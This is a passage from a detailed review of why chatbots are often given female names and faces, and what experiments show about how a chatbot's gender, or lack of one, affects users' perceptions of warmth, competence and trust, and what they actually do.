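Flirtation was a problem for x.ai, though a very rare one. Mic reports that somebody asked its assistant, Amy, out on a date nearly every month in 2015, which Mortensen said he had not anticipated. Amy politely declined, explaining that it was an artificial intelligence. By comparison, x.ai arranged hundreds of thousands of meetings during its test period. Lacy's article cites a much higher rate from Robin Labs, which made an assistant for commercial drivers and reported that 5% of interactions were explicit. Drivers using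 an assistant at work are a different group from people arranging meetings by email, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of names.

Making a chatbot male or neutral may not stop abuse. Poncho was male, and his makers still prepared for users who swore at him. He answered "Uh ... rude" and let them choose between "Sorry" and "Whatever". If they did not apologise, he announced a short break and stopped replying. Feldman remembers a male colleague saying he wished the genderless bot would make him a sandwich. None of these companies published figures comparing abuse of a female version with abuse of a neutral one, so their reason is still a plausible guess.

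### Developers who gave no reason

Lacy's article from April 2017 reports some developers' reasons, but several companies gave none. Apple, Google and Facebook did not respond to questions for the article, and Alaska Airlines would not explain why its assistant was called Jenn. The messaging company Kik said that it did not track the gender of the 20,000 bots on its platform.

Pypestream, a messaging company, told Lacy that most of its bots were genderless by design. Microsoft also told Lacy that the "vast majority" of bots on its Bot Framework, a toolkit for outside developers, had no gender or personality. Jung reports that Feine and colleagues found at least one gender cue in 874 of the 1,375 chatbots in the directory of company chatbots, or 64%, and none in the other 501. This confirms that their 77% figure for female-presenting chatbots is a share of those with a gender, so about 49%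 of the whole directory presented as female.

Journalists rarely interviewed the makers of the remaining third. A company that calls its chatbot Account Help, or a small shop that accepts a vendor's stock picture of a woman, has little to explain to the press, unlike a company that hires a Pixar film maker to create a gender-neutral character. Published reasons therefore come disproportionately from people who thought hard about gender, and probably make the typical choice look more deliberate than it was.

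James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues that accepting a default is still a choice. He told Wong that a company that makes an assistant female by default is deciding what most people will use, even if they can change the setting. His point about responsibility is sound, but a company that buys a chatbot may give little thought to a default that the vendor chose deliberately.

Other makers, such as Amazon with Alexa, have denied choosing a gender. *A Running List of AIs That Their Creators Claim Are Genderless* (Albert, 2016) includes Cortana, Siri and Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina*. All three had a feminine voice or were called "she". Albert was unsure whether Siri's claim to be genderless came from its makers.

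### Explanations from outsiders

Stuart Geiger, an ethnographer at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Wong that engineers who automate a task have in mind the people who used to do it. In the United States in 2014, about 94% of secretaries and administrative assistants were women. Engineers could be influenced in this way without prejudice or planning, so Geiger's explanation is plausible for developers who never gave a reason. It fits a scheduling assistant called Amy better than the banking chatbot KAI, although many bank tellers are also women.

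According to Jung, UNESCO's 2019 report gives male-dominated development teams as one reason so many assistants are female. SiliconANGLE had made a similar observation about the men who led the work on Siri and Cortana. Camire, without accusing anyone of malice, told Lacy that a group of straight men building an AI would probably want to hear a woman's voice.

The small companies in the 2017 articles are consistent with this. A woman ran Kip, a woman helped to write KAI and two women designed the replies of Amy and Andrew, and none of these products was offered only as a female character. But Oren said Kasisto hired a woman to help make its bot neutral, so the company may have planned a neutral bot before she joined.

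Jung also mentions a counter-example, an online virtual city of Amsterdam. Its main founder was a woman, its team was mixed and its philosophy was "access for all", yet only 9% of its users were women. This shows that a diverse team doesn't guarantee diverse users, though that is a separate issue from a character's gender. PwC Luxembourg's *How to create a (almost) gender-friendly chatbot* nevertheless recommends adding a company's diversity champion or a human resources specialist to the software team.

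No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked conversation designers why they gave a chatbot a gender. The nearest recent evidence concerns how people in technology imagine users. In *Characterizing the Default Persona During Design*, Sim, Radka and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to picture a user of a health watch, a home security system, a social media platform or augmented reality glasses. Participants invented a first name and described the person's day, education and character. The researchers recorded which pronouns participants used, without telling them that the study was about gender.

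| Participants | Number | Pictured a man | Pictured a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 213 | 69% | 30% |
| Students on a professional master's programme | 34 | 76% | 24% |
| People who had worked as developers or product managers | 182 | 76% | 24% |

Who buys the products does not fully explain the gap. Women and men had been equally interested in owning the security system, but 88% of the people with development experience pictured a man using it. Social media came closest to balance, but 57% of them still pictured a man.

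Among participants with development experience, 50% of the women described a female user, compared with 18% of the men. The group had 144 men and 34 women. If half had been women and each sex had answered the same way, about 34% would have described a female user, up from 24%. This gives some support to the argument about teams, though 34 women are too few for a precise estimate, and a balanced team would still have pictured mostly men.

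Sim and colleagues did not study chatbots or the characters that designers create, so their results cannot directly explain Sofia. They could matter in combination with what x.ai reported, because a designer who pictures a male customer and believes that men prefer a female assistant would choose Amy. Nobody has tested this whole explanation, and x.ai gave no numbers to support its claim.

### The dilemma described at Delft

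Jung's thesis distinguishes three layers for a designer to consider when these reasons conflict. At the level of interaction, designers want a pleasant conversation, and at the level of the goal, they want the user to complete the task. At the level of society, they should consider whether the character strengthens a stereotype. A bank might find that customers like Sofia and finish more requests with her, but thousands of conversations a day would also present a woman as someone who takes instructions.

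A utilitarian, who judges an action by the total good it produces, might accept the stereotype when the benefit is large. Jung's strongest example is a fire evacuation, where a male voice would make sense if people treated it as more authoritative. For ordinary products, Jung prefers dialogical ethics, in which people with different backgrounds work out an answer together and keep discussing it after the launch. Jung's model for this is moral case deliberation, a structured discussion that Dutch hospitals use for difficult cases. For Sofia, the bank would invite customers and an ethicist to join the marketing team before choosing a name. Jung does not settle who decides if the participants disagree.

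The thesis assumes that designers feel this dilemma. Jung based that part of the work on earlier research and discussed it with academics at an online workshop in April 2022, but did not interview working designers. Law and Oren did describe weighing such considerations. The designers in Amico's essay said that the client wanted a woman, so they had less of a dilemma.

The project's poster, also titled *Ethics, Gender, and Agents*, presents the work as six guidelines for designers. The advice is to choose a metaphor, such as "trained professional", by its warmth and competence, to favour warm metaphors and to match the metaphor to the task. None of the six guidelines mentions gender. Jung hoped that a well-chosen role could outweigh the stereotypes attached to a woman's or a man's name. But a designer who follows the advice on warmth without knowing that aim could easily repeat Microsoft's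 reasoning and create the same kind of assistant.

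## Experiments on whether a female chatbot works better for companies

Developers who gave commercial reasons for a female chatbot relied on the claim that customers find it warmer or more human, so they trust and like it more, and so they finish more tasks, buy more or come back. Only these changes in behaviour earn a company money, but most experiments test the earlier steps. Researchers show people a chatbot with a woman's or a man's name and picture, or let them use it, and then ask for ratings. Few researchers have recorded what customers did next, and those who did mostly studied telephone voices or human staff.

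### Warmth and humanness

*The most human bot* (Borau, Otterbring and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known scientific case for female chatbots. It argues that machines seem to lack warmth and feelings, and that people attribute both to women more than to men, so female cues make a machine seem more human. The researchers tested this in five online studies with more than 3,000 participants in total. They preregistered four of the studies, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data, so they could not easily pick out convenient results afterwards.

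Two of the studies compared women with men, two compared female bots with male ones, and the last compared female and male chatbots in a health setting. Borau (2021) describes the scales in *Why is AI mostly presented as female in pop culture and demos?* One used the "march of progress", the drawing of an ape turning step by step into a modern human, and participants marked how "evolved" they thought female or male bots were. Another started with a robot instead of an ape. The researchers also asked which emotions people attributed to the bots, and ran an implicit association test, which uses response speed to infer how closely people connect two ideas.

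Female bots scored as more human on both drawings, on the implicit test and on most of the questions about emotions. The exceptions were negative qualities, on which male bots seemed more human. In the health study, participants preferred the female chatbot. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot seeming more human and therefore more likely to consider each person's needs.

These studies are good evidence that people associate women with humanness. They are weaker evidence that this explains why participants preferred the female health chatbot, because someone who likes a chatbot for any other reason may also rate it as more human. The health study also measured attitudes, and participants can report a favourable attitude to a chatbot without giving anything up.

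Rese and Witthohn, in *Recovering customer satisfaction after a chatbot service failure* (2025), used a setting closer to the bank's. They based a chat on a real mistake that Klaro, the WhatsApp chatbot of the German phone company Klarmobil, made during a search for a new contract. In early 2023, 300 people in Germany, with an average age of 30, each read one version of the chat and imagined being the customer. The chatbot was Klara, with a cartoon woman's face, Klaas, with a man's, or Klaro, with a face that the researchers intended as neutral. In half the versions the chatbot recovered and made the right offer, and in the other half it never did.

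Klara scored an average of 4.53 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 4.09 for Klaas and 4.32 for Klaro. The gap between Klara and Klaas was a little over a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person. Ratings of the two chatbots would therefore mostly overlap. The chatbot's gender explained only about 2% of the variation in warmth.

Rese and Witthohn also found that Klaas seemed clearly colder than Klara when the chatbot failed (0.58 points), but not when it recovered (0.28 points). These two gaps may be the same size, because the test of whether gender changed the effect of failing found no reliable difference (p = 0.29, meaning that chance alone would often produce one this large). The results are therefore only weak evidence that customers forgive a female chatbot more easily.

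Other studies have found no difference in warmth. In *Trusting Chatbots* (Qiu, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, psychology students spent about ten minutes with an investment adviser called Anna or Paul, choosing their replies from buttons. Helme-Guizon, Broyer and colleagues tested a well-being chatbot twice in *Beyond Gender Stereotypes*, first as a screenshot of a welcome message and then as a working program that recommended exercises. The table compares these results with those from the phone contract chat.

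| Experiment | Participants | Contact with the chatbot | Warmth of female and male versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rese and Witthohn | 300 | Read a finished chat | 4.53 and 4.09 out of 7 |
| Qiu | 116 | Used it, with buttons | 3.30 and 3.15 out of 5; may be chance |
| Helme-Guizon and colleagues, first study | 297 | Saw a screenshot | No significant difference |
| Helme-Guizon and colleagues, second study | 474 | Chatted freely | No significant difference |

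Qiu's sample was too small to detect a modest gap, so the thesis doesn't contradict the German result. The two well-being studies are harder to dismiss because, if the true gap had been as large as the one between Klara and Klaas, the first would have had about a 90% chance of detecting it, and the second a higher one. Helme-Guizon and colleagues also took their chatbots' names and attitude questions from Borau and colleagues, and worked in a similar field, but found no difference in attitude or in intention to use the chatbot.

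One possible reason is that any chatbot that asks how someone is feeling may seem warm, so a well-being chatbot's name and picture add little. If so, a woman's name would add more warmth to a chatbot that sells phone contracts. Nobody has tested this by giving the same names to both kinds of chatbot.

As with warmth, it is unclear whether female chatbots seem more human. Readers of the phone contract chat found Klara, Klaas and Klaro about equally human, and Qiu's students rated Anna and Paul almost the same (3.90 and 4.01 out of 7). Both groups gave their ratings after a whole conversation, whereas the scales based on drawings measured how people think of female and male bots. *Mind the Style* (2026) cites earlier research that found how human a chatbot seems depends less on warmth than on clarity, consistency and precise language. If so, a chatbot that misunderstands a simple request would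 seem like a machine whatever its name.

Social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone rather than something, may follow a similar pattern. In two studies from 2025, Nickel and colleagues found that female agents raised it indirectly, through another judgement. In an indirect effect of this kind, people see more of some quality in a female agent, and those who see more of that quality also feel more social presence. Such an effect can exist even if female and male agents have the same average score for social presence, so it does not by itself show that a company would increase social presence by choosing a female agent.

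### Competence, trust and the subject of the conversation

The stereotype that makes women seem warmer also makes them seem less competent, so a company that chooses a female chatbot might gain in perceived warmth but lose in perceived competence. Studies of text chatbots have mostly not found this loss. Klara scored slightly higher for competence than Klaas (4.42 and 4.17 out of 7), and Anna scored about the same as Paul, although people associate investment advice with men. Neither difference was statistically significant. *How Social Cues Influence the Perception of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Brünker, Hofeditz and Lekscha, 2025) tested three versions of an office assistant with 179 people. Gender cues raised ratings of sympathy and competence, but it made no difference whether the cues were male or female.

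Earlier results disagree with these and with each other. Rese and Witthohn cite two experiments from 2020. In one, by Toader and colleagues, people rated a female chatbot as more competent than a male one. In the other, by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg, male voice assistants seemed more competent. The use of speech in the second experiment may explain part of the difference. Rese and Witthohn also suggest, as an explanation, that their respondents were young people who meet many competent women in everyday life. This would also fit Qiu's students, who were 21 on average and three-quarters women. If they are right, a bank with older customers can't safely assume the same result.

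The subject of the conversation may matter as well. Baxter and colleagues tested this in 2018 with six working chatbots on Facebook Messenger. Three answered questions about banking, which the researchers considered a neutral subject, and three about mechanics, which they considered masculine. Within each subject, the chatbots followed the same script apart from the introduction. One had a woman's name and picture and the colour pink, one had a man's name and picture and the colour blue, and one had neither. Sixty people took part, in groups of 20, and each group used the banking and mechanics chatbots of one type. The researchers told them only afterwards that the experiment was about gender.

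Average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, was as follows:

| Chatbot | Banking | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Female (AIB Alice, Mechanic Marie) | 3.67 | 3.21 |
| Male (AIB Alan, Mechanic Mark) | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| No gender (AIB Bot, MyMechanic Bot) | 3.89 | 4.22 |

Alice did slightly better than Alan at the bank, but with 20 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. Marie scored about half a point lower than Mark, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. The clearest result was that people were more satisfied with genderless chatbots than with female or male ones, which doesn't help a company choose between Sofia and David.

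Users also rated the chatbots on traits that people associate with men, such as "assertive", and with women, such as "friendly". Baxter and colleagues combined the ratings into a score from 1 (female) to 7 (male). Of the six chatbots, Marie had the most feminine score, 4.34, and Mark the most masculine, 5.86, although their scripts were the same. At the bank, Alice and Alan had almost equal scores. Baxter and colleagues conclude that people apply stereotypes to a chatbot mainly when its gender doesn't match what they expect for its subject. Rese and Witthohn cite McDonnell and Baxter's 2019 journal article on the work as evidence that people prefer a match. But mechanics was the only stereotyped subject in the 2018 experiment, and the researchers suggested repeating it with a subject such as childcare.

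In *How Can I Help You?*, Pinelli, Sarda and Bry asked people what a genderless conversational agent should be like in situations designed to be stereotypically male or female. Participants expected a more masculine agent in the male situations and a more feminine one in the female situations. The study measured what people thought suitable before using a chatbot, which is a weaker test than asking them after they have used one.

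In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine...* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026), participants evaluated an assistant that appeared female or male and did a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. The researchers measured credibility as competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. They found no overall preference for female assistants. Assistants that participants perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones, while the credibility of those perceived as masculine did not depend on the task.

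For a company, this makes a very feminine chatbot a riskier choice than a masculine one, since both the possible gains and the possible losses are larger. But researchers can randomly assign only which picture participants see, not how feminine it seems to them. People who see an assistant as very feminine may also hold stronger stereotypes about who should do which job. If so, differences between participants would explain part of the pattern, and making a chatbot more feminine would affect people differently.

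Videira and DeAndrea's result seems to clash with Qiu's, since Anna did a masculine job without any loss of competence. This may be because Qiu's result concerns "very feminine" chatbots. Anna had a woman's name and photograph but used the same script as Paul. A chatbot that also called customers "sweetie" might have done worse. The bank's Sofia, with a woman's face and plain answers, is more like Anna.

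### The step from ratings to results

Even if customers find a chatbot named Sofia warmer than one named David, researchers still need to show that this warmth changes what customers do, and by enough to matter, before they can say Sofia is better for the bank.

In Rese and Witthohn's results, readers were far more satisfied when the chatbot solved the problem than when it did not (5.22 and 1.81 out of 7). Warmth had a small separate effect on satisfaction, and competence had a larger one. By a rough calculation from their estimates, the warmth that Klara gained over Klaas would raise satisfaction by about a tenth of a point, compared with 3.4 points for solving the problem. A bank would probably gain more from reducing the number of questions its chatbot misunderstands than from choosing between names.

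More warmth can also be unwelcome when people want to get something done, as most users of a bank's chatbot do. *Mind the Style* notes that an informal, friendly manner can increase social presence but seem unsuitable for such tasks.

*Conversational Agents With Voice* (Heßler, Pfeiffer and Unfried, 2023) tested a human-like voice for an assistant used in microlending, the lending of small sums. According to the University of Giessen's page on the study, the voice increased social presence, empathy and trust, but participants invested less. The researchers attribute this to a stronger feeling of being watched. The experiment varied whether the assistant spoke, not whether it was female, so it doesn't show which name a bank should choose. It does show that a company can't assume more trust will bring more sales.

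To get closer to behaviour, Qiu asked students to imagine they had €1,000 and say how much they would invest in the plan the chatbot had recommended. Averaged over all versions, students who had talked to Paul would invest €596 and those who had talked to Anna €598. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference of up to about €100 in either direction. The money was also imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own.

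Customers' preferences don't show whether a female chatbot works better, because a person can prefer one assistant and get more done with another. At the Edinburgh workshop on voice assistants, most people asked for a robotic or neutral voice, while x.ai said that its customers tended to choose an assistant of the opposite sex.

### What customers did

The strongest evidence in favour of female agents comes from debt collection by telephone. In *Does Bot Gender Matter?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,136 calls that Chinese credit card companies had made with AI voices to people one or two days late with a payment. The odds that a customer promised to pay were 28.3% higher with a female voice than with a male one. For example, if 48% of customers promised to pay when called by a male voice, about 54% would do so when called by a female one.

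The researchers think a female voice makes tense calls calmer. Customers interrupted female voices less often and used fewer negative words with them, and the advantage was larger with customers who were uncooperative from the start. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for pitch, loudness and speed.

Unlike in a laboratory experiment, these were real customers with real debts, but a designer and the client chose the voices, sometimes trying several, rather than assigning them at random. Guo and colleagues compared only calls within the same product line, where the script stayed the same, and used several statistical methods to correct for the choice of voice. But the data covered only 20 combinations of product line and voice, so one unusually persuasive woman's voice, used for many calls, could make women's voices in general look more effective. The study also measured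 promises to pay rather than payments, though the companies told the researchers that promises were a good guide to payment.

Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voices to 123,946 outgoing chatbot calls in five field experiments, described in the working paper *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (revised May 2026). They found no voice that worked best everywhere. Gender mattered only in combination with emotional tone, and gentle and stern tones both persuaded more people than a flirtatious one. The effects also differed with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the size or wealth of the city and the day of the week.

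This paper is better evidence than the other on whether gender has a general effect, because it used random assignment and many more calls. It doesn't refute the result on debt, since a female voice might help with angry debtors but not with other customers. A company would still have to run its own test to find out whether a female voice would help with its calls.

Text has no tone of voice, so neither result transfers directly to Sofia. The closest evidence from written conversations concerns human staff. For *Customer Discrimination in the Workplace* (2023), Kelley, Lane and colleagues worked with an online travel agency in Sub-Saharan Africa whose sales agents answered customers by chat. Every day, the researchers randomly assigned each agent a female or male name, which was the customers' only clue to the agent's gender. A browser plugin hid the name from the agent, so the name could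 not affect how the agent behaved.

The study covered more than 2,000 customers from 70 countries. About 7.6% of customers bought something when the agent had a male name, compared with about 3.8% when it had a female name. Customers answered agents with female names more slowly, wrote less expressively and were less likely to go from an enquiry to a purchase. They did not bargain harder with these agents or harass them more. The researchers found similar results for customers inside and outside Africa.

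This effect is far larger than any in the chatbot experiments, and it counts against giving a chatbot a female name. However, the customers believed they were writing to a person, and they might not apply the same bias to a program. They may also have had doubts about women as travel agents that they would not have about a female chatbot that looks up an account balance.

*In online business, opposites attract*, from the Mendoza College of Business, describes another study of human staff, with a different result. When customers knew the gender of the online consultants who recommended products, purchases rose only for products that women had recommended, and men bought significantly more of these. This is closer to x.ai's report about its customers. The two studies of staff differ in country, product and type of conversation, and any of these could explain why a woman's name helped in one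 and hurt in the other. Their conflicting results make it hard to defend a general rule that customers buy more from women.

### A test that would settle it for one company

Nobody seems to have published a field experiment that randomly varied the gender of a company's text chatbot and recorded what customers did. Running one would not be difficult. Rese and Witthohn point out that companies can switch between male, neutral and female versions easily and cheaply, and a website can do so for each new visitor.

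The bank could show some customers Sofia and others David, then compare the share who completed a transfer or found an answer, the share who gave up and telephoned, the number of complaints, and the share who used the chatbot again within three months. Repeat use would help to show whether an effect wears off as the chatbot becomes familiar. A shop would also measure purchases and returns, because sales that are later returned earn it nothing.

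The number of customers matters more than in a rating study. If 60% of customers finish their task with David, the bank would need about 9,300 customers for each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 62% with Sofia. About 600 for each version would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one at the travel agency. A large bank could reach either number quickly, but a small shop might never have enough customers to tell whether a modest difference was real.

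Comparing one woman's name with one man's would not be enough to isolate the effect of gender. Customers may like Sofia because it sounds young or Italian, and dislike David because it reminds them of a relative. The bank could use five or six names of each gender and check whether the women's names do better as a group, which would avoid the problem of the single persuasive voice in the debt calls.

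A chatbot built on a language model also needs something like the travel agency's plugin. If the system prompt names the model Sofia, it may write differently than it would as David, and the bank would be testing both the name and the writing style. The bank could isolate the effect of the name by showing it on the customer's screen but leaving it out of the prompt. A second pair of versions, with the names in the prompt, would show what happens in a normal launch.

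Borau suggests giving each user a male or a female bot at random, with equal probability, to stop companies from making women the default. A company that did this for ethical reasons would only need to keep records to make it an experiment too. It should also include a version with no gender, since Baxter and colleagues' users were most satisfied with the genderless AIB Bot and MyMechanic Bot. Comparing only Sofia with David couldn't show whether Account Help was better than both.

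## Experiments on chatbots with no stated gender

A bank can avoid choosing between Sofia and David by giving its chatbot no stated gender, as the makers of most leading general assistants have done. But customers might like such a chatbot less, or still see it as a woman or a man, as some users did with Kip, a blue penguin.

### What a company might lose

The largest experiment on chatbots with no stated gender is reported in *Rethinking feminized service bots* (2024). Aumüller and colleagues had 1,064 people try a bank's chatbot that had either an abstract icon or a human face of ambiguous gender. Participants asked it for information such as the bank's opening hours, then reported what gender they saw in it and how much they would like to use it. Finally, they chose their ideal avatar from a range of abstract icons and female, male and gender-ambiguous faces.

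According to *Who is ready for a gender-ambiguous chatbot?*, the poster on this experiment, men preferred a female-looking chatbot significantly more strongly than women did, and women were more open to gender-ambiguous designs. People who saw their preferred gender in the chatbot had a significantly higher intention to use it.

The researchers could not randomly assign people to a match, so the last result is not firm evidence for giving customers the gender they want. Someone who enjoyed the chat may have picked an ideal avatar that looked like the one they had just used, in which case liking the chatbot led to the match rather than resulted from it. Nobody used a version with a clearly female or male face, so the experiment can't show what a bank would lose by replacing Sofia with a logo.

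Two smaller experiments did make that comparison, and neither found that genderless chatbots did much worse. In Baxter and colleagues' experiment, users were most satisfied with the genderless chatbots. In the other, readers of the German phone contract chat rated the neutral chatbot, Klaro, between Klara and Klaas for warmth.

The avatar may have little effect on whether people use a chatbot. *Chatbots in Banking* (2025) reports two online studies, with 1,931 people in total, of what predicts people's intention to use a bank's chatbot. The strongest predictors were its relevance, its usefulness and how much people enjoyed it. The user's gender did not predict intention, so women and men may want different faces but be equally willing to use the chatbot.

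### Which gender people see in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's name and logo carry no gender cues, which makes it a good test of whether people assign it a gender themselves. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, ran five preregistered studies with 1,552 people. In some, participants first watched a video of about a minute in which ChatGPT did a task, such as explaining evolution or helping with computer code. The table shows four of the results, and the totals include everyone who answered the question.

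| Task | Possible answers | Male | Female | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a video, then choose a gender | Male, female | 75% | 25% | Not offered |
| Watch a video, then choose a gender | Male, neutral, female | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| Give ChatGPT a human first name | Any name | 69% | 17% | 15% |
| Watch a video, then give it a human first name | Any name | 72% | 13% | 15% |

In the naming studies, participants said afterwards which gender they associated with the name they had chosen. Between 7% and 8% of them chose Chad, the most popular name, probably because it sounds like "ChatGPT". Wong and Kim therefore repeated the analysis without any name that began with "Ch". Of the remaining names that participants considered male or female, 78% were male in one study and 83% in the other.

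The results depend heavily on which answers people could give. When "neutral" was available, 93% chose it, and the other 7%, seven people, chose "male". Wong and Kim report that 71% of participants saw ChatGPT as male, but this is 915 of the 1,289 people who leaned one way or the other. Of these, 801 had no neutral answer available, 468 had to think of a human first name, which usually has a gender, and only 20 could easily have avoided choosing a side.

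The studies therefore show that people lean towards "male" when they have to pick a chatbot's gender, not that most users think of ChatGPT as a man. The lean could still matter, because a customer who has no opinion about Account Help's gender may call it "he" when telling a friend about it.

Wong and Kim suspected that people tended to see ChatGPT as male because of the stereotype that men are more competent, since its best-known abilities were tasks such as summarising and coding. In their last study, 300 people watched a video of ChatGPT either summarising a text or giving a user emotional support, then rated its gender on an eight-point scale with no midpoint. Only 31% of those who saw it give emotional support placed it on the male side. The average ratings for the two videos were on opposite sides of the scale's centre, but each was less than half a point from it.

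This reversal is the best evidence for the stereotype explanation. A general habit of seeing men in ambiguous things, which Wong and Kim also considered, would not predict that emotional support makes ChatGPT seem female. People who see a face in an electrical socket, for example, usually see a man's. Another possibility is that ChatGPT seems male because its training text came mostly from men. That does not easily explain why people who had seen no video chose male names, although many of them may already have used ChatGPT.

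For a company, the reversal means that a chatbot's task can signal gender even if its name and picture do not. Account Help might seem slightly male when it explains interest rates and slightly female when it comforts a customer who has lost their savings to fraud.

### Later evidence

People in early 2023 were judging a new product, and their impressions could have changed as chatbots became ordinary. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least once a week, 47% saw them as ungendered, 25% as more male than female and 16% as more female than male. The other options were "both" and "unsure".

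Of the people who picked a side, about 62% picked male, a weaker lean in the same direction as in 2023. The share who saw no gender was much smaller than the 93% in Wong and Kim's study. The two groups were judging different things, so this does not show that regular use leads people to see a gender. Wong and Kim's participants had watched one short video, while the British respondents were thinking of the chatbots they normally used. Some of those chatbots may have had a persona, and about one in eight regular users heard spoken replies at least as often as they read written ones.

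Han and colleagues (2025), cited by Fadaei and colleagues, found that people tend to see gender-neutral chatbots as male, both when asked directly and on implicit measures, although the chatbot's occupation can change this. Steeds and colleagues (2026), also cited by Fadaei and colleagues, found that implicit stereotyping of ChatGPT persisted over time and with experience. Heyselaar suggested that social reactions to machines fade with familiarity, but gender stereotypes about chatbots do not seem to have faded.

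### Wording without a name or a face

Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues tested whether wording alone gives a chatbot a gender in *It seemed like an annoying woman* (2021). They built a chatbot that answered students' questions about exam registration and wrote three versions of its replies with the same information. When a student had missed the deadline, the impersonal version replied that the examination office did not accept late registrations, the empathetic version began with "I'm really sorry", and the matter-of-fact version told the student to pay attention to deadlines.

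Each of the 127 participants, all from the United States, used one version and then answered the question "If you had to assign a gender to the chatbot, what would it be?" The options were male, female and genderless. Even with that wording, 85 people (67%) chose genderless. The other 42 answered differently depending on the version:

- Of the 12 people who saw a gender in the impersonal version, ten saw a man.
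- About 35% of those who used the empathetic version gave it their own gender, and 5% gave it the opposite one.
- The matter-of-fact version had no clear pattern. One woman wrote that it "was bossy and rude and seemed like an annoying woman".

Vanderlyn and colleagues suggest that an empathetic chatbot without gender cues may be better than an explicitly neutral one, because users can project their own gender onto it and no single stereotype applies. However, only about 40 people used each version, so the 35% is roughly 15 people. The suggestion also doesn't fit well with Wong and Kim's finding that emotional support made ChatGPT seem more female. One difference is that Wong and Kim's participants watched somebody else receive the support, while Vanderlyn and colleagues' participants received it themselves.

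In the experiment, people rated the empathetic chatbot 0.74 points more likeable than the impersonal one on a five-point scale, while the matter-of-fact one scored hardly higher than the impersonal one. In the other study, changing Klaas to Klara raised warmth by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. The studies measured different qualities with different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a bank wanting a friendlier chatbot could rewrite its replies and keep the name Account Help.

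Wording is harder to control with a language model, since nobody writes its replies in advance. Fadaei and colleagues instructed models to be neither masculine nor feminine, but they still came across as slightly masculine, like the impersonal exam chatbot, which was read as male. Women rated the models as slightly more masculine than men did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Fadaei and colleagues warn that telling a model to be neither differs from giving it no instruction, so the result doesn't show how a model comes across when its developer never mentions gender.

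Of the three models, GPT-5.5 generally seemed the least masculine when told to be masculine, and Mistral Medium 3.5 seemed the most feminine when told to be feminine. A bank that switches to another company's model could therefore change how female or male its chatbot seems, even if it keeps the same name, logo and instructions.

Neither experiment shows which words a developer should avoid, because both changed the whole style at once. Prakash noted in 2024 that researchers had not thoroughly examined how specific features of wording affect a chatbot's perceived gender.

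### Faces between male and female

Some developers want a chatbot with a human face but without a clear gender. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) tested such faces with 359 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, in almost equal groups of women, men and non-binary people. Most experiments include too few non-binary participants to analyse separately.

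Reina and colleagues showed participants nine computer-generated faces in random order and told them the faces were for a virtual assistant in development. Thirty other people had rated the faces in an earlier test, and the researchers used three as feminine, three as masculine and three as neutral. The new participants rated each face's likeability and attractiveness, and their own willingness to interact with it. They also rated its agency, such as the ability to lead and make decisions, and its communion, such as the ability to show affection and empathy. Stereotypes associate agency with men and communion with women.

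The gender of the face had no significant effect on any rating. The participants' own gender had a large one:

| Average rating of all nine faces | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.38 | 2.73 |
| Agency (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.52 | 3.26 |
| Communion (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 4.36 | 3.15 |
| Willingness to interact (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 4.52 | 2.77 |
| Attractiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 53 | 28 |

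Finding no effect from the faces' gender is weak evidence about avatars on real websites. These faces stopped at the forehead and had no hair, make-up or clothes, and Reina and colleagues think the cues may have been too subtle to trigger stereotypes. A smiling woman with long hair and a headset might have produced a different result. There were also only three faces of each kind, so one unusually unfriendly face could have hidden a real difference.

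Reina and colleagues had expected non-binary participants to prefer the neutral faces, but these participants rated all three kinds low. One explanation is that they reject gender stereotypes and so resisted questions about whether a face looks tender or like a leader. They also scored far lower than the other groups on questionnaires about sexism and prejudice against men. When the researchers took those scores into account, the gaps in likeability, agency and communion were no longer significant, while those in attractiveness and willingness to interact shrank but remained.

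That analysis can't establish the cause, because the groups' attitudes differed so much that it is hard to separate the effects of attitude and identity statistically. Non-binary participants may also like virtual assistants less in general, which the questionnaire did not measure.

Reina and colleagues conclude that neutral avatars may do harm, and recommend customisable faces that combine expressive masculine and feminine features. Their results support only part of this. Neutral faces did not win over the people they might seem designed for, but they did no worse than feminine or masculine ones. The experiment did not include faces with mixed features or let participants customise anything, so the recommendation is still a hypothesis.

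### Leaving cues out, mixing them or offering a choice

Researchers use "neutral" for designs that have little in common. The neutral faces in Reina and colleagues' study have few gender cues but are still human, so they are closer to Aumüller and colleagues' ambiguous face than to ChatGPT's logo, which has no gender cues. A face with a beard and lipstick has both masculine and feminine cues. People may see no gender in the logo, disagree about the gender of a face with few cues, and see the face with mixed cues as a deliberate portrayal of someone who is neither a typical man nor a typical woman.

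The results for one of these designs therefore do not apply to another. The male lean in the ChatGPT studies is little evidence of how people would see a bearded face with lipstick, and the low ratings from non-binary participants are little evidence of how they would rate a logo. The best evidence on mixed gender cues comes from speech. Reina and colleagues cite a study of Sam, a synthetic voice that Danielescu and colleagues developed with non-binary and transgender people. Non-binary listeners were significantly more likely than others to prefer a non-binary voice, particularly one that balanced masculine and feminine features. A comparable test of text chatbots would need avatars that non-binary people had helped to design.

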